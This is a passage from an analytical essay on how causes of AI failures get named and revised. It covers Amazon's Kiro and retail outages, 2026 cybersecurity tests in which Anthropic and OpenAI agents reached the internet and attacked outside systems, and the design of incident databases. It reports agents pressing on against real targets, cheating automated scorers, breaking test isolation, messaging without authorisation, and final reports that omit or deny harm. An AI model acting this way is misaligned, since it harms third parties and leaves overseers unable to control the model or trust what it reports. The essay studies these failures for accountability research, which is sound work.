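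The engineer only partly fits Elish's description, because the engineer had real control over the agent's access but probably much less over what the agent did with it. Amazon built Kiro, employed the engineer and ran the permission system, so it could fix all of these causes regardless of which one it named. Which cause Amazon names matters more to Kiro's customers, because they need to know how the agent behaves when someone gives it too much access by mistake.

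### Amazon's retail outages of early 2026

Three weeks later Amazon published another correction of the Financial Times, this time about Amazon's shopping site. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the site had four high-severity incidents in a week, including a six-hour incident that kept shoppers from checking out. A document for a meeting about the incidents originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of the previous year. Somebody deleted the reference before the meeting, but the Financial Times saw both versions.

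Amazon responded that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. This response and the draft could both be true, though they seem to conflict. Amazon was describing outages from about a week, while the draft covered several months. "GenAI-assisted changes" is also a broader category than AI-written code, because it could include a change a person made on an AI system's advice.

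The deletion doesn't prove a cover-up, since somebody may have been correcting a mistake in the draft. But the draft is a reasonable lead because its writer probably had access to internal incident records. Those records would show which changes the writer had in mind. Other internal documents, which Roytburg cites from CNBC, give the draft some support. In them, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, acknowledged that the company had not fully established safeguards for using generative AI.

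In the one incident that involved AI, Amazon says an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, yet it also says the cause was "unrelated to AI". It blames an engineering team's error and systems that let the error spread further than it should have. But if the engineer would not have made the change without the advice, the advice was a but-for cause by Amazon's own account.

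The wiki page would help settle how much the AI tool contributed. If the page explicitly gave the wrong instruction, an engineer reading it directly might have made the same mistake, and the tool would have contributed mainly by hiding how old the page was. If the tool drew a conclusion that wasn't on the page, fixing the tool would do more good than updating the wiki. The word "inferred" in the press statement suggests that the tool drew its own conclusion, but a single word is weak evidence.

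The term "moral crumple zone" fits this case better than the Kiro case. The engineer could have checked the advice, but if the company encourages its staff to use such tools, it can hardly treat their reliance on one as a purely personal mistake. Roytburg's article overstates AI's role. It presents "its own AI initiatives" as the reason the site kept breaking, although the deleted draft had called them a factor, and its headline links the site's crashes in general to advice that Amazon connected with a single incident.

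### Agents that left their test environments

In July and August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents in cybersecurity tests had reached the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. The two obvious explanations were a faulty test set-up and bad behaviour by the models. Both companies revised their accounts within weeks.

Anthropic's tests were supposed to have no internet connection, but they had one because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that built them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers want. The instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, so it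 mistook real systems for part of the exercise, which Anthropic thought was arguably reasonable.

The July post already contained evidence against that explanation. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. A false belief that everything was simulated can't explain those runs, although the model may still have believed the target was part of the exercise.

Irregular's misconfiguration also affected OpenAI's models, as OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August. The fact that models from two developers went wrong in the same environment supports the environment as a cause. It doesn't rule out the models as a cause too, because they could share a tendency to press on with a task.

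By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) no longer treated the incidents as "operational issues alone" and named motivated reasoning and recklessness as problems with the models. Anthropic also admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. On 9 September, it said it regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

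Anthropic had changed its mind after reruns. If Claude Mythos 5 had been honestly mistaken, clearer signs of the real internet should have stopped it. Anthropic tested this with edited replays of the kind that Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend. Adding such signs just before the model committed to its plan raised the share of runs in which it wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but barely changed its actions. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet made it abandon its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

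Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, without the rest of the run. The copies judged 79% of the outputs likely to come from real systems, whereas the model had clearly said so in only about 1% of its steps during the incident. It could evidently recognise the signs, but the context of the task biased how it read them.

Other models, placed at the same decision point, tended to be more cautious. Mythos 5 held back on its next step about 23% of the time, most of the others did so between 53% and 67% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 did so every time. Under the formula from the Kiro example, replacing Mythos 5 with one of the typical models would have prevented between about 39% and 57% of its harmful next steps, and replacing it with Opus 5 would have prevented all of them. Anyone who claims that "the model" caused an incident therefore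 needs to state what they are comparing it with. These figures are rough because the reruns cover only one step and the other models had to continue from Mythos 5's earlier actions.

The reruns also undermined the July post's most reassuring finding, that Anthropic's latest research model had stopped once it identified its target as real. When restarted from that point, the model stopped only about 5.5% of the time, so the original result seems to have been mostly luck.

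Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated from the internet. That is almost certainly right, which makes the misconfiguration a necessary cause. But the July explanation was incomplete because it left out behaviour that mattered about as much. Anthropic's reruns are good evidence of that, particularly since they undermine its own earlier account, though they relied heavily on AI graders and simulated responses from outside systems. Anthropic has since given METR wide access for an independent investigation.

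A separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute helps distinguish the two explanations. The institute had turned internet access on deliberately, so no misconfiguration was involved. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 still took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, which shows that this kind of behaviour doesn't require an accidental connection. The set-up may still have played a part, because the institute named unclear instructions about using the internet as a possible contributing cause. But it didn't make the behaviour inevitable, since the model stayed within bounds in the other 34 runs.

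### What changed in OpenAI's account

Anthropic's agents found the connection open, but OpenAI's had to break through the isolation, so a simple misconfiguration could not fully explain the OpenAI incident. OpenAI's first statement, on 21 July, described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving a test called ExploitGym, with some of the usual safeguards deliberately switched off (OpenAI, 2026). "Hyperfocused" describes what the models did more than why they did it.

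OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) lists several contributing factors. The models cheated, persisted with impossible tasks, communicated without authorisation and took on one another's goals. OpenAI had not applied its production safeguards to the test, the isolation had unknown flaws, and staff had failed to escalate warning signs from late May.

The set-up and the agents' behaviour depended closely on each other. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (22%) of the test's 898 tasks, and those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Removing impossible tasks would probably have removed most of the pressure to cheat, but a model that reported failure and stopped would have caused no harm with the same tasks. In a later test, a model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI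 used the instructions and harness from its public ChatGPT. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Outside investigators disagreed with OpenAI about the agents' motive. OpenAI's August account describes looking up solutions as a primary motive, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed to want mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many were already confident that their tasks were impossible. OpenAI's account partly supports this conclusion, because it says that most agents already had the right answer and continued because they wrongly expected a stricter scorer. The motive affects the choice of fix, because hiding the answers better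 would do little about agents that already have them.

The investigators spent six days in total at OpenAI. Their remit did not include OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs, and the company could redact non-public information. They stated that, except where noted, no redaction removed anything important to their conclusions. Their view of the motive deserves considerable weight because it rests on more than a thousand transcripts, but they did not check OpenAI's report as a whole.

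"Model behaviour" also needs explaining. OpenAI found that complex cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had reinforced it. Anthropic tested a similar idea by training a version of Claude on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. In a simplified simulation of the OpenAI incident, that version attacked the outside company in 38% of runs, while none of the eight other models tested did. Anthropic could not find a definite root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Still, if cheating in training contributed, an "AI error" came partly from decisions people made about training.

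News stories and databases did not always include the revisions. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) mentions the safety measures Anthropic announced on 31 August, but its AI-written summary gives misconfigured test environments as the only cause. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, a report on the September assessment, says near the top that "the cause was not a model deciding to break out" and then quotes the sentence about misconfiguration. That is literally true, but it is a strange lead because the assessment's main new finding was about the models.

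The European Commission may also soon choose which causes to single out. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing both companies' answers and could open formal investigations that month. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment, although legal experts have questioned whether the law covers research. The Commission has power over developers, so, like the food agency that looks beyond the drought, it has reason to look for causes that developers control.

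### A rule for such disputes

A report can avoid most of these arguments by listing every cause whose removal would have prevented the harm, along with who controls each one. It can leave out conditions that nobody would want to change, such as the electricity supply. It should count causes that duplicate each other as one.

| Case | Cause | Would removing it have prevented the harm? | Who controls it |
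| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AWS outage | A role with too much access | Yes | AWS |
| AWS outage | Kiro's choice to delete | Probably, if the newspaper's sources are right | Amazon, as Kiro's developer |
| AWS outage | No mandatory peer review | Probably | AWS managers |
| Retail incident | An outdated wiki page | Probably | Whoever maintains the page |
| Retail incident | The AI tool's inference | Unclear without the page | The tool's developer |
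| Retail incident | The decision to follow the advice | Yes, on Amazon's account | The engineer and the team |
| Anthropic's tests | An open internet connection | Yes | Irregular and Anthropic |
| Anthropic's tests | Mythos 5 carrying on despite the evidence | Probably, for its own incident | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's tests | Agents' willingness to attack outside systems | Yes | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's tests | Flaws in the isolation | Probably | OpenAI and its software supplier |
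| OpenAI's tests | No live monitoring | Probably | OpenAI |

A long list can leave everyone with little of the blame, so the last column names who is responsible for each repair, including repairs the report's author would prefer to leave to someone else. The third column needs honest answers, and an answer of "probably" is a reason to look for a test. Anthropic, for example, tried adding a reminder to attack only the systems named in the task. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier. Clearer instructions at the start of a run lasting many hours might therefore have prevented much less than one would expect.

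## Recording the cause in an incident database

A database with thousands of entries needs labels that researchers can count, because listing every cause and who controls it is practical only for a handful of disputes. It also needs rules for what each label means, who assigns it, and what to do when the account of an incident changes.

### From news story to record

The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository is a third large public catalogue, alongside AIID and AIM. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) compares how AIID and AIM collect their material. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) compared AIID with AIAAIC and submitted an incident to each to learn how the process worked.

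| | AIID | AIM | AIAAIC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source of material | Submissions, mostly news articles | Clusters of articles from a news intelligence platform | Submissions from anyone |
| Who accepts an entry | Human editors | Language models | Reviewers, before publication |
| Size | 1,460 incidents in 2026 | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in 2026 | 905 entries in May 2024 |
| Where a cause can appear | Description, notes and added classification schemes | Summary and labels, both by software | Description, with fields for technology and "issues" |
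| Access to the data | Weekly snapshots of the database | Downloads of up to 100 results | A Google Sheet, with harm data for premium members |

AIID and AIAAIC share only six fields: an identifier, a title, a description, a date, the developer and the deployer. Neither has a basic field for the cause, and Agarwal and Nene conclude that both lack the detail needed to identify causes.

AIID's procedure is the best documented. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to enter each article or court filing as a "report" and then attach it to an "incident", the editors' own account of the event. That account is usually one paragraph of about 500 characters on what happened, how AI was involved and who suffered harm. Editors should leave out technical claims that the sources don't establish. They write "allegedly" or "reportedly" for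 a contested claim, but state a court's finding or a company's admission directly. They don't try to settle every claim they record.

Editors make one causal judgement when they decide whether to include an event. They apply the but-for test to public reports, leaving an event out if they judge that the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Because editors try to exclude cases where AI made no difference, researchers can't use AIID to measure how often people wrongly blame AI.

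The rules on harm also exclude some of the best available evidence on causes. Atherton and McGregor advise against including routine downtime or degraded performance unless a source documents a serious consequence. That would probably exclude Claude Code's decline in early 2026, and it might exclude the outage of Amazon's cost-tracking tool. Yet Anthropic wrote some of the most detailed public postmortems about this kind of failure.

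Editors attach new information about an event, such as a lawsuit or a regulator's report, to the existing incident instead of creating a separate entry. They can also add an optional dated note about a correction or an investigation. When two sources are equally good, editors base the record on the earliest one that is free to read. This makes the record easy to check, but the earliest reports often have the weakest evidence about why something failed.

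A researcher who analyses an old snapshot of the database may count causes that the editors have since revised. Atherton and McGregor recommend noting the snapshot's date and checking important findings against the live site.

### Split and merged events

AIM groups articles within a rolling window of four days, so if a newspaper returns to a story two weeks later, the software may treat the new article as a separate event. This is a problem for recording causes, because better explanations tend to come out later. An early article that blames a chatbot and a later one that blames a faulty database could end up as two entries with different causes.

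Mengesha and colleagues searched both catalogues for cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. AIM had 77 matching entries for 2025 in the United States. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained.

Of the 12 matching entries in AIID for the same year, six described individual cases, three described safety tests, and three were composite accounts of a wider pattern. Two of the composite accounts contributed almost all of the estimated 10,014 to 110,025 instances of harm. Counting each entry once would give one person's death the same weight as a company's statement about thousands of users.

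AIID calls a new event a "variant" of an old one if it involves the same system, similar causes and similar harm, so an editor needs some idea of the cause before deciding whether to merge them. If the system is unknown or the mechanism differs, Atherton and McGregor prefer to link the events as related incidents, which doesn't imply that they share a cause.

Editors match reports to incidents by hand, and Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) warn in *Automating AI Failure Tracking* that the editors' judgements may be inconsistent. They propose software that ranks existing incidents by how closely their text resembles a new report. This should help editors find an event that is already in the database. It would probably be less reliable for finding variants, because two news stories about crashes of the same car can read almost identically even if a faulty sensor caused one crash and a software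 update caused the other.

### "Known" and "potential" causes

Researchers have added their own classification schemes to AIID, and two of them deal with causes. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, designed one called Goals, Methods and Failures, or GMF. They accept that outsiders seldom know the exact cause of an incident, so their annotators start with what is easy to find out and work towards what is hard:

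1. Read the reports and label the system's goal, such as translation.
2. Look up earlier incidents with the same goal to see what technology those systems used.
3. Use that history and expert knowledge to label the likely technology, such as a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models.
4. Look up incidents with the same technology, and label the likely technical failures. One example is concept drift, in which the patterns a model learned in training no longer hold.

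Annotators attach a passage from the reports to each label and can explain their reasoning. They also mark their confidence. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page defines a "known" failure as one that almost certainly contributed to the incident and a "potential" failure as one that probably did.

This design is good because readers can look at the passage and disagree with the label, later annotators can upgrade a "potential" cause when evidence appears, and an incident can have any number of causes. The first 41 incidents that Pittaras and McGregor labelled averaged 3.78 technical failures each.

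In that first batch, 48.68% of labels were "known" and 51.32% were "potential". The "known" share was probably lower for causes alone, because the total includes goals, which Pittaras and McGregor describe as nearly always known. Judging from the averages, there were roughly 300 labels, about 50 of them for goals. If every goal label was "known", only about 39% of the labels for technologies and failures were "known".

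Even some of the "known" causes look doubtful. The most common is "generalization failure", which normally means a system did badly on cases unlike those it learned from. Annotators marked it as known in 68 incidents and as potential in 24. To be almost certain of it, they would need to know what was in the training data, which journalists rarely find out. Confirming a "limited dataset" requires the same knowledge. It is the most common "potential" failure, with 26 incidents, but isn't among the five most common "known" ones. Annotators may have used "generalization failure" mainly to describe what they could see the system doing.

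Looking up earlier labels is a sensible way to guess the cause of a single incident, but if annotators mislabeled the first few translation failures, later annotators would start from those mistakes. The counts would then partly reflect the annotators' earlier guesses.

GMF also has no way to mark a cause that someone proposed and later evidence ruled out. An annotator can delete the label, but the next person to read the old news story may add it again.

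Paeth and colleagues reported in 2024 that only 188 of about 750 incidents in the database, about a quarter, had GMF labels, and the database has nearly doubled in size since then. They also found that GMF works poorly for misuse, because a malicious deepfake involves no technical failure for annotators to label.

### MIT's single main cause

The other scheme, MIT's causal taxonomy, records the entity responsible, whether the outcome was intentional, and when it occurred. Software assigned the labels, according to the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page. The counts on that page cover 988 incidents, about two-thirds of the total that Mengesha and colleagues found in 2026.

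| Field | Label | Incidents | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entity | AI | 699 | 71% |
| Entity | Human | 281 | 28% |
| Entity | Other | 8 | 1% |
| Intent | Unintentional | 560 | 57% |
| Intent | Intentional | 416 | 42% |
| Intent | Other | 12 | 1% |
| Timing | Post-deployment | 958 | 97% |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | 22 | 2% |
| Timing | Other | 8 | 1% |

The entity field records whichever entity is "presented as the main cause of the risk". The 71% in the first row is therefore the share of incidents in which AI was presented as the main cause, which is not necessarily the share it caused. MIT's researchers developed the scheme to sort descriptions of risk in published documents, and they wanted to know how each author presented the risk. When the scheme is applied to an incident, the label depends on how reporters described what happened.

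The definitions make this worse because choosing poor training data counts as a human cause. Suppose a hiring tool rejects women because its developers trained it on biased records. The same failure is likely to get the label "AI" if an article says that the tool discriminated, but "Human" if the article says that the developers used bad data.

AIID's entry rule also conflicts with the count. Editors include an incident only if they think the harm would probably not have happened in the same way without AI, so they judged AI a probable but-for cause of the 281 incidents labelled "Human" too.

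Suppose 100 incidents each required both an agent's mistake and a carelessly granted permission. A field that allows only one cause might list AI for 70 and humans for 30, and a reader could wrongly conclude that better permissions would have prevented only 30. Two yes-or-no fields would record both causes for all 100, showing that fixing either one could have prevented every incident. The Minab entry's single label, "AI", can mislead readers in the same way as the one-cause field.

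The totals also show a mismatch between the intent and entity fields. There are 416 intentional incidents but only 289 with a human or "other" cause, so at least 127 intentional incidents must have "AI" as the entity. Some of these may be scams, and others may be systems that worked as their owners wanted. In either case, a person probably chose the outcome, but the entity field doesn't record that person.

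Researchers can learn very little from the timing field because nearly all incidents in AIID involve systems already in use and so get the same label, even if the fault dates from training.

Trends in these labels also need careful interpretation. MIT's *Incident Timeline* shows the share of incidents attributed to humans rising every year from 2021 to 2025. Over much of the same period, reports about systems that generate video, voices or images grew to around half the total. Journalists could simply have reported more deepfake scams, so the rise isn't good evidence that AI systems became more reliable. MIT advises treating such patterns as indicative. Its tracker also labels about half of incidents intentional, compared with 42% on AIID's page, although both apply the same scheme to the same database, probably because they used different versions of the data or the software.

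### MIT's test of its own labels

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study of whether language models can assign these labels as consistently as people. The researchers chose 10 incidents from AIID, including at least one from each of seven risk areas. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research labelled every incident separately and then settled their disagreements. Eight models labelled the same incidents, and the researchers compared their labels with those the reviewers had agreed on.

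Two reviewers classified incidents under five schemes, which covered severity of harm, risk level under the EU's AI Act, cause, broad area of risk and a narrower subdivision of that area. On a standard scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement was only "fair" for severity, at 0.31, and "moderate" for the AI Act risk level, at 0.56.

The researchers scored causes by counting exact matches across 30 labels, three per incident. Every model matched the agreed labels more often than the two reviewers had matched each other, by what MIT calls a comfortable margin. This implies the reviewers disagreed on several of the 30 labels.

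But the comparison favors the models. The reviewers wrote the agreed labels themselves, so each reviewer will normally be closer to those labels than to the other reviewer. If they had matched each other on 24 of the 30 and settled the other six by accepting three of each person's answers, each would match the agreed labels on 27. A model that matched those labels on 26 would then beat the "human" score of 24 while doing worse than either reviewer.

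The sample is also very small. If two people agree on 8 of 10 incidents, their long-run rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. The researchers used the same 10 incidents to improve the instructions for the AI Act labels and then to test them, so the improved scores may not hold for new incidents. MIT plans a larger study with some incidents held back for testing, which should address both problems.

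A larger study of the same kind still couldn't show whether the recorded causes are correct. MIT told the reviewers to use only the reports and ignore anything else they knew about an incident. That is the right rule for testing how faithfully a model's labels reflect the reports. But MIT concludes that the models have "comparable accuracy to the human baseline", and "accuracy" is the wrong word, because nobody compared any label with what had gone wrong.

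The models also varied in consistency, which doesn't guarantee accuracy because a model can repeat the same mistake every time. When the researchers ran each model three times on the same incident, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same label 94% of the time on average, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 69% of the time.

### Why 86% agreement can be poor

Exact matches are easy to understand, but they can make raters look much better than they are when one label is very common. Suppose two raters read the same 100 entries. Each labels 90 "AI" and 10 "Human", and they agree on 86.

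| | Rater B: "AI" | Rater B: "Human" | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rater A: "AI" | 83 | 7 | 90 |
| Rater A: "Human" | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

If both had assigned their labels at random in the same proportions, they would have agreed on "AI" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and on "Human" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), or 82% in all. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters achieved:

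(0.86 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.22

That kappa is near the bottom of the "fair" range. If each rater had used the two labels equally often, they would have agreed 50% of the time by chance, and the same 86% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.72.

Kappa can understate agreement when the labels are this lopsided, so the table is useful too. The raters were fairly consistent about "AI", but each attributed 10 incidents to human causes, and they agreed on only three of them. Someone studying human causes would therefore get a mostly different set of incidents depending on which rater's labels they used.

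The same calculation gives a rough benchmark for MIT's causal labels. Labels assigned at random in the proportions shown on AIID's page would agree about 58% of the time on entity, 50% on intent and 94% on timing, an average of 67%. An exact-match score of 80% would therefore be only about 13 percentage points above chance. The pilot's 10 incidents had a different mix of labels, so its benchmark would differ somewhat.

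### Perfect agreement on a wrong story

Suppose a newspaper reports that the travel agency's passport scans leaked because an employee opened a phishing email. Two raters read the article carefully and both choose "Human", but the logs show that no such email existed. If they read a hundred articles this well, kappa will be 1, even though every article that gets the cause wrong will still produce a wrong label.

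Suppose 80 of the 100 articles give the right cause, there are two possible labels, and a rater reads each article correctly 90% of the time. The rater gets 72 labels right by reading accurate articles correctly and another 2 by misreading inaccurate ones (20 × 0.1), for a total of 74. Perfect reading would raise the total to 80, and only more accurate articles could raise it further. The figure of 80 is invented, and the calculation depends on it.

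Careful readers can also agree on the cause from a company's account that the company later revises. Two people reading Anthropic's first post about its agents' intrusions in July 2026 would probably both have recorded the cause as a failure of the test environment. By the end of August, Anthropic had added the models' own recklessness as a cause.

Human coding with more checks can catch a misreading of an article, but it also can't easily catch an error in the article itself. An earlier scheme from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology classifies harm. Two annotators worked independently on every incident, colleagues reviewed the results, and somebody checked a random selection before publication. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page still warns readers to expect mistakes. Paeth and colleagues, some of whom worked on that scheme, found that clearer definitions and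 examples reduced disagreement between annotators but didn't remove it.

### Uncertainty that editors can't remove

Paeth and colleagues distinguish facts that somebody has but hasn't shared from facts that nobody can recover. Mandatory reporting would reveal more of the unshared facts, but no law would close every gap in the databases.

Some incidents also have no clear start or end. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare-benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues point out that nobody knows exactly when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use, and that the harm has no obvious end, since some children went into foster care. An incident that lasts for years may involve several versions of a system with different faults, so a correctly identified cause may explain only part of it.

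They don't think missing facts are a reason to give up on recording causes, since aviation and cybersecurity investigators also work with incomplete information. They advise recording the uncertainty and revising it, as GMF's confidence marks allow. That seems right, although the marks help only if researchers keep them when counting causes.

The more immediate problem is that companies don't share what they know. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, explains that an honest written account of a failure could become evidence against the company in court. McGregor, who founded AIID, had hoped that companies and governments would contribute their own records, but after eight years they mostly haven't. He advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn the lessons into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability.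 This could make products safer, but it would leave public databases as dependent on journalists as they are now.

### What the entries can teach about responsibility

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, accept that the AI Incident Database (AIID) has largely failed as a way to learn about technical causes. They examined 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. Editors had tagged 163 reports as responses to an incident, a label originally meant for official statements from the developer or deployer. Only five fitted that definition, and none had enough technical detail for other developers to learn from.

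One exception is a study by Carl Macrae, mentioned by Richards and colleagues, that identified 24 sources of risk behind the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car. Macrae could do this because official investigators had published detailed findings, which is rare for AI incidents.

One defence of the database is that it shows how people react to a failure, including whom they hold responsible and who responds. Microsoft published a blog post promising to improve after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages, but opened a formal inquiry within a month when one of its products harmed an organisation. Companies that answered journalists often placed responsibility on someone else. After hospitals found that a tool for predicting sepsis made far more errors than advertised, a spokesperson for its developer said that customers could adapt the tool themselves.

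The slant in a news story is part of the evidence when the aim is to study which causes people choose to name. A researcher can't tell from the spokesperson's remark why the sepsis tool failed, but can record that the developer drew attention to a cause its customers controlled. With enough such records, researchers could measure how often companies name causes outside their own control, without needing server logs.

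The numerical findings are less secure. The developer and deployer were the same organisation in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of the 48 incidents with tagged responses. That is about 16 incidents, compared with 22 at the overall rate, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Neither party was known in 9.4% of all incidents but in 29% of those with responses, or about 14 compared with an expected 4 or 5. That difference is too large to be chance, but it may come from the tagging. Editors had started to tag reactions from victims, parents and legislators, who are often the only people who can respond to an anonymous deepfake. AIID has since widened its definition of a response to include action by regulators and courts.

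Richards and colleagues make a persuasive case for studying reactions, as long as researchers don't treat the incidents as a representative sample. Journalists prefer surprising or controversial stories, and most of AIID's reports are in English. The number of reports on an incident also doesn't measure public interest. One frequent contributor told the researchers that they stopped looking for more reports when new articles added nothing or they ran out of time.

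## Estimating how often stated causes hold up

Nobody appears to have published a study that checks the first public explanations of AI failures against later findings, so nobody can yet give a reliable percentage for how often stated causes are right. Databases count causes, but those counts mostly reflect what journalists and companies said at the time. Some related evidence comes from a large project that re-enacted reported incidents and from a few failures that official bodies later investigated in depth.

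### The nearest thing to an audit

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, collected 253 public reports of AI agent incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. They used AI models for most of the work. One model compared each record with the most detailed source it could open, such as a company's postmortem, a security advisory or the victim's own account. It confirmed 168 records as they stood and 76 after a correction, found that two conflicted with their sources, and could not confirm the other seven.

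The corrections don't show that fewer than 1% of reports get the cause wrong. Most of them concerned a number, a date or the name of a model. The researchers also didn't try to preserve the first explanation of each incident, so some records may already have included later revisions. If a news story repeats a company's explanation, comparing the story with the company's postmortem doesn't test whether the explanation is true.

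The second stage of the project tested causes more directly, using 108 offline replications of 96 incidents. Each replication had a matched control that lacked only the hazard blamed in the report. For the Replit deletion, the blamed hazard was that development work and the live site shared a database. In the replication, an agent has to fix a bug, and running the usual tests wipes the live records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. Five current models wiped the records in about half of the runs with the shared database and in none of the 15 control runs.

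The replication supports the explanation that Replit and its customer agreed on, because it shows that an ordinary task can cause serious data loss when the database is shared. But the original agent may not have deleted the data by running tests, so the replication can't show that the incident happened this way.

Across all 108 replications, the five models gave these results:

| Result | Replications |
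| --- | --- |
| Harm clearly more common with the blamed cause than without it | 32 |
| Some harm with the blamed cause, but too little for a clear difference | 23 |
| No harm in any run with the blamed cause | 51 |
| Harm, but no finished control run | 2 |

The researchers then retried the 51 failures, using older or weaker models for some and adjusting the set-up for others, and reproduced the harm in 39 of them. That brings the total to 96 of 108, or 89%, the figure in the paper's abstract. This is not the share of reports that name the right cause, because an incident counts as replicated if even one run ends in harm, and the researchers had favoured incidents with the most detailed sources.

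A failed replication doesn't show that a report is wrong. Seven of the 12 replications that never worked involved destructive actions or cloud operations, including a version of the Kiro deletion at Amazon. The reports of these incidents describe the harmful command but little of what led the agent to it, so the researchers had to guess the rest. The result depends heavily on those guesses. When a different model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the first versions, only six pairs of versions agreed on whether the incident repeated.

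Wang and colleagues took 208 harmful runs, returned to the first harmful step in each, and changed one thing at a time. In 118 runs, at least one change cut the rate of harm by half or more, and in 62 of those, two or more different changes did. An explanation that named a single cause would therefore have left out another in about half of the runs where the researchers found any cause. Some of the changes overlap, so the true share may be lower, but the result suggests that a proper audit would probably often grade stated causes as incomplete.

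### How a proper audit would work

Auditors would first need a random sample of incidents, drawn before anyone checks which ones were later investigated. The AI Incident Database is a poor source because its entry rule screens out many events that somebody wrongly blamed on AI. Collecting news stories as they appear would be better. For example, auditors could take every story from a given month in which somebody blamed an AI system for a failure, or in which an AI product failed and somebody blamed something else. They could then group the stories by event and draw events at random.

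Next, they would copy the first stated cause word for word, including any "may have" or "reportedly", and record who said it and when. They would also save the page, since publishers can change it. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological study of recent incidents, separates the evidence that an agent acted from the evidence about why it acted. An audit should do the same, because one claim can hold up when the other does not. Nobody has seriously disputed that Anthropic's models entered other organisations' systems in 2026, but the company's explanation of why they did so changed within weeks.

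A third step is to look for a reference investigation, a later inquiry with better access to evidence. It should describe the records it used and shouldn't rely on the account the auditors are checking. A company's own inquiry can qualify, but the auditors should report those cases separately. An agent's description of its own failure shouldn't qualify. Wang and colleagues found that in 77 of the 136 runs where agents built on Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm, the final message omitted or denied it.

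Two judges would then compare each frozen claim with the later finding and grade it as confirmed, incomplete, wrong or unresolved. They should work separately, from texts with the names of companies and news outlets removed. They will still recognise some famous cases, but most incidents aren't famous. Agreement between judges who can see each other's grades is weak evidence that the grades are reliable. For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) had a second person review all 487 records in their catalogue, but that person could see the existing labels, so the paper sensibly reports no agreement rate.

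Wang and colleagues had a model relabel 72 incidents without showing it the earlier labels. It chose the same root cause for 55 of them, a kappa of 0.70. If human judges agreed about as often when assigning the four grades, they would disagree on roughly one case in four. A third judge could settle those cases, but the auditors should publish the original disagreements.

Anyone estimating how often stated causes hold up should also keep unresolved cases in the total. These will include many of the most complicated failures, so leaving them out could make stated causes look more reliable than they are.

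### Four older cases

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car, with an operator in the driver's seat to supervise it, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The next day the city's police chief, Sylvia Moir, said Uber was likely not at fault, as Jenkins reported in *Police Say Uber Is Likely Not at Fault* (2018). Moir had watched video from the car and thought Herzberg had come out of the shadows too suddenly for a person or a computer to avoid her easily. Moir also told the Arizona Republic that the crash was "unavoidable", and news outlets around the world repeated her conclusions, according to Phoenix New Times' *Tempe Police Chief Regrets Premature Blabbing About Self-Driving Uber Crash*.

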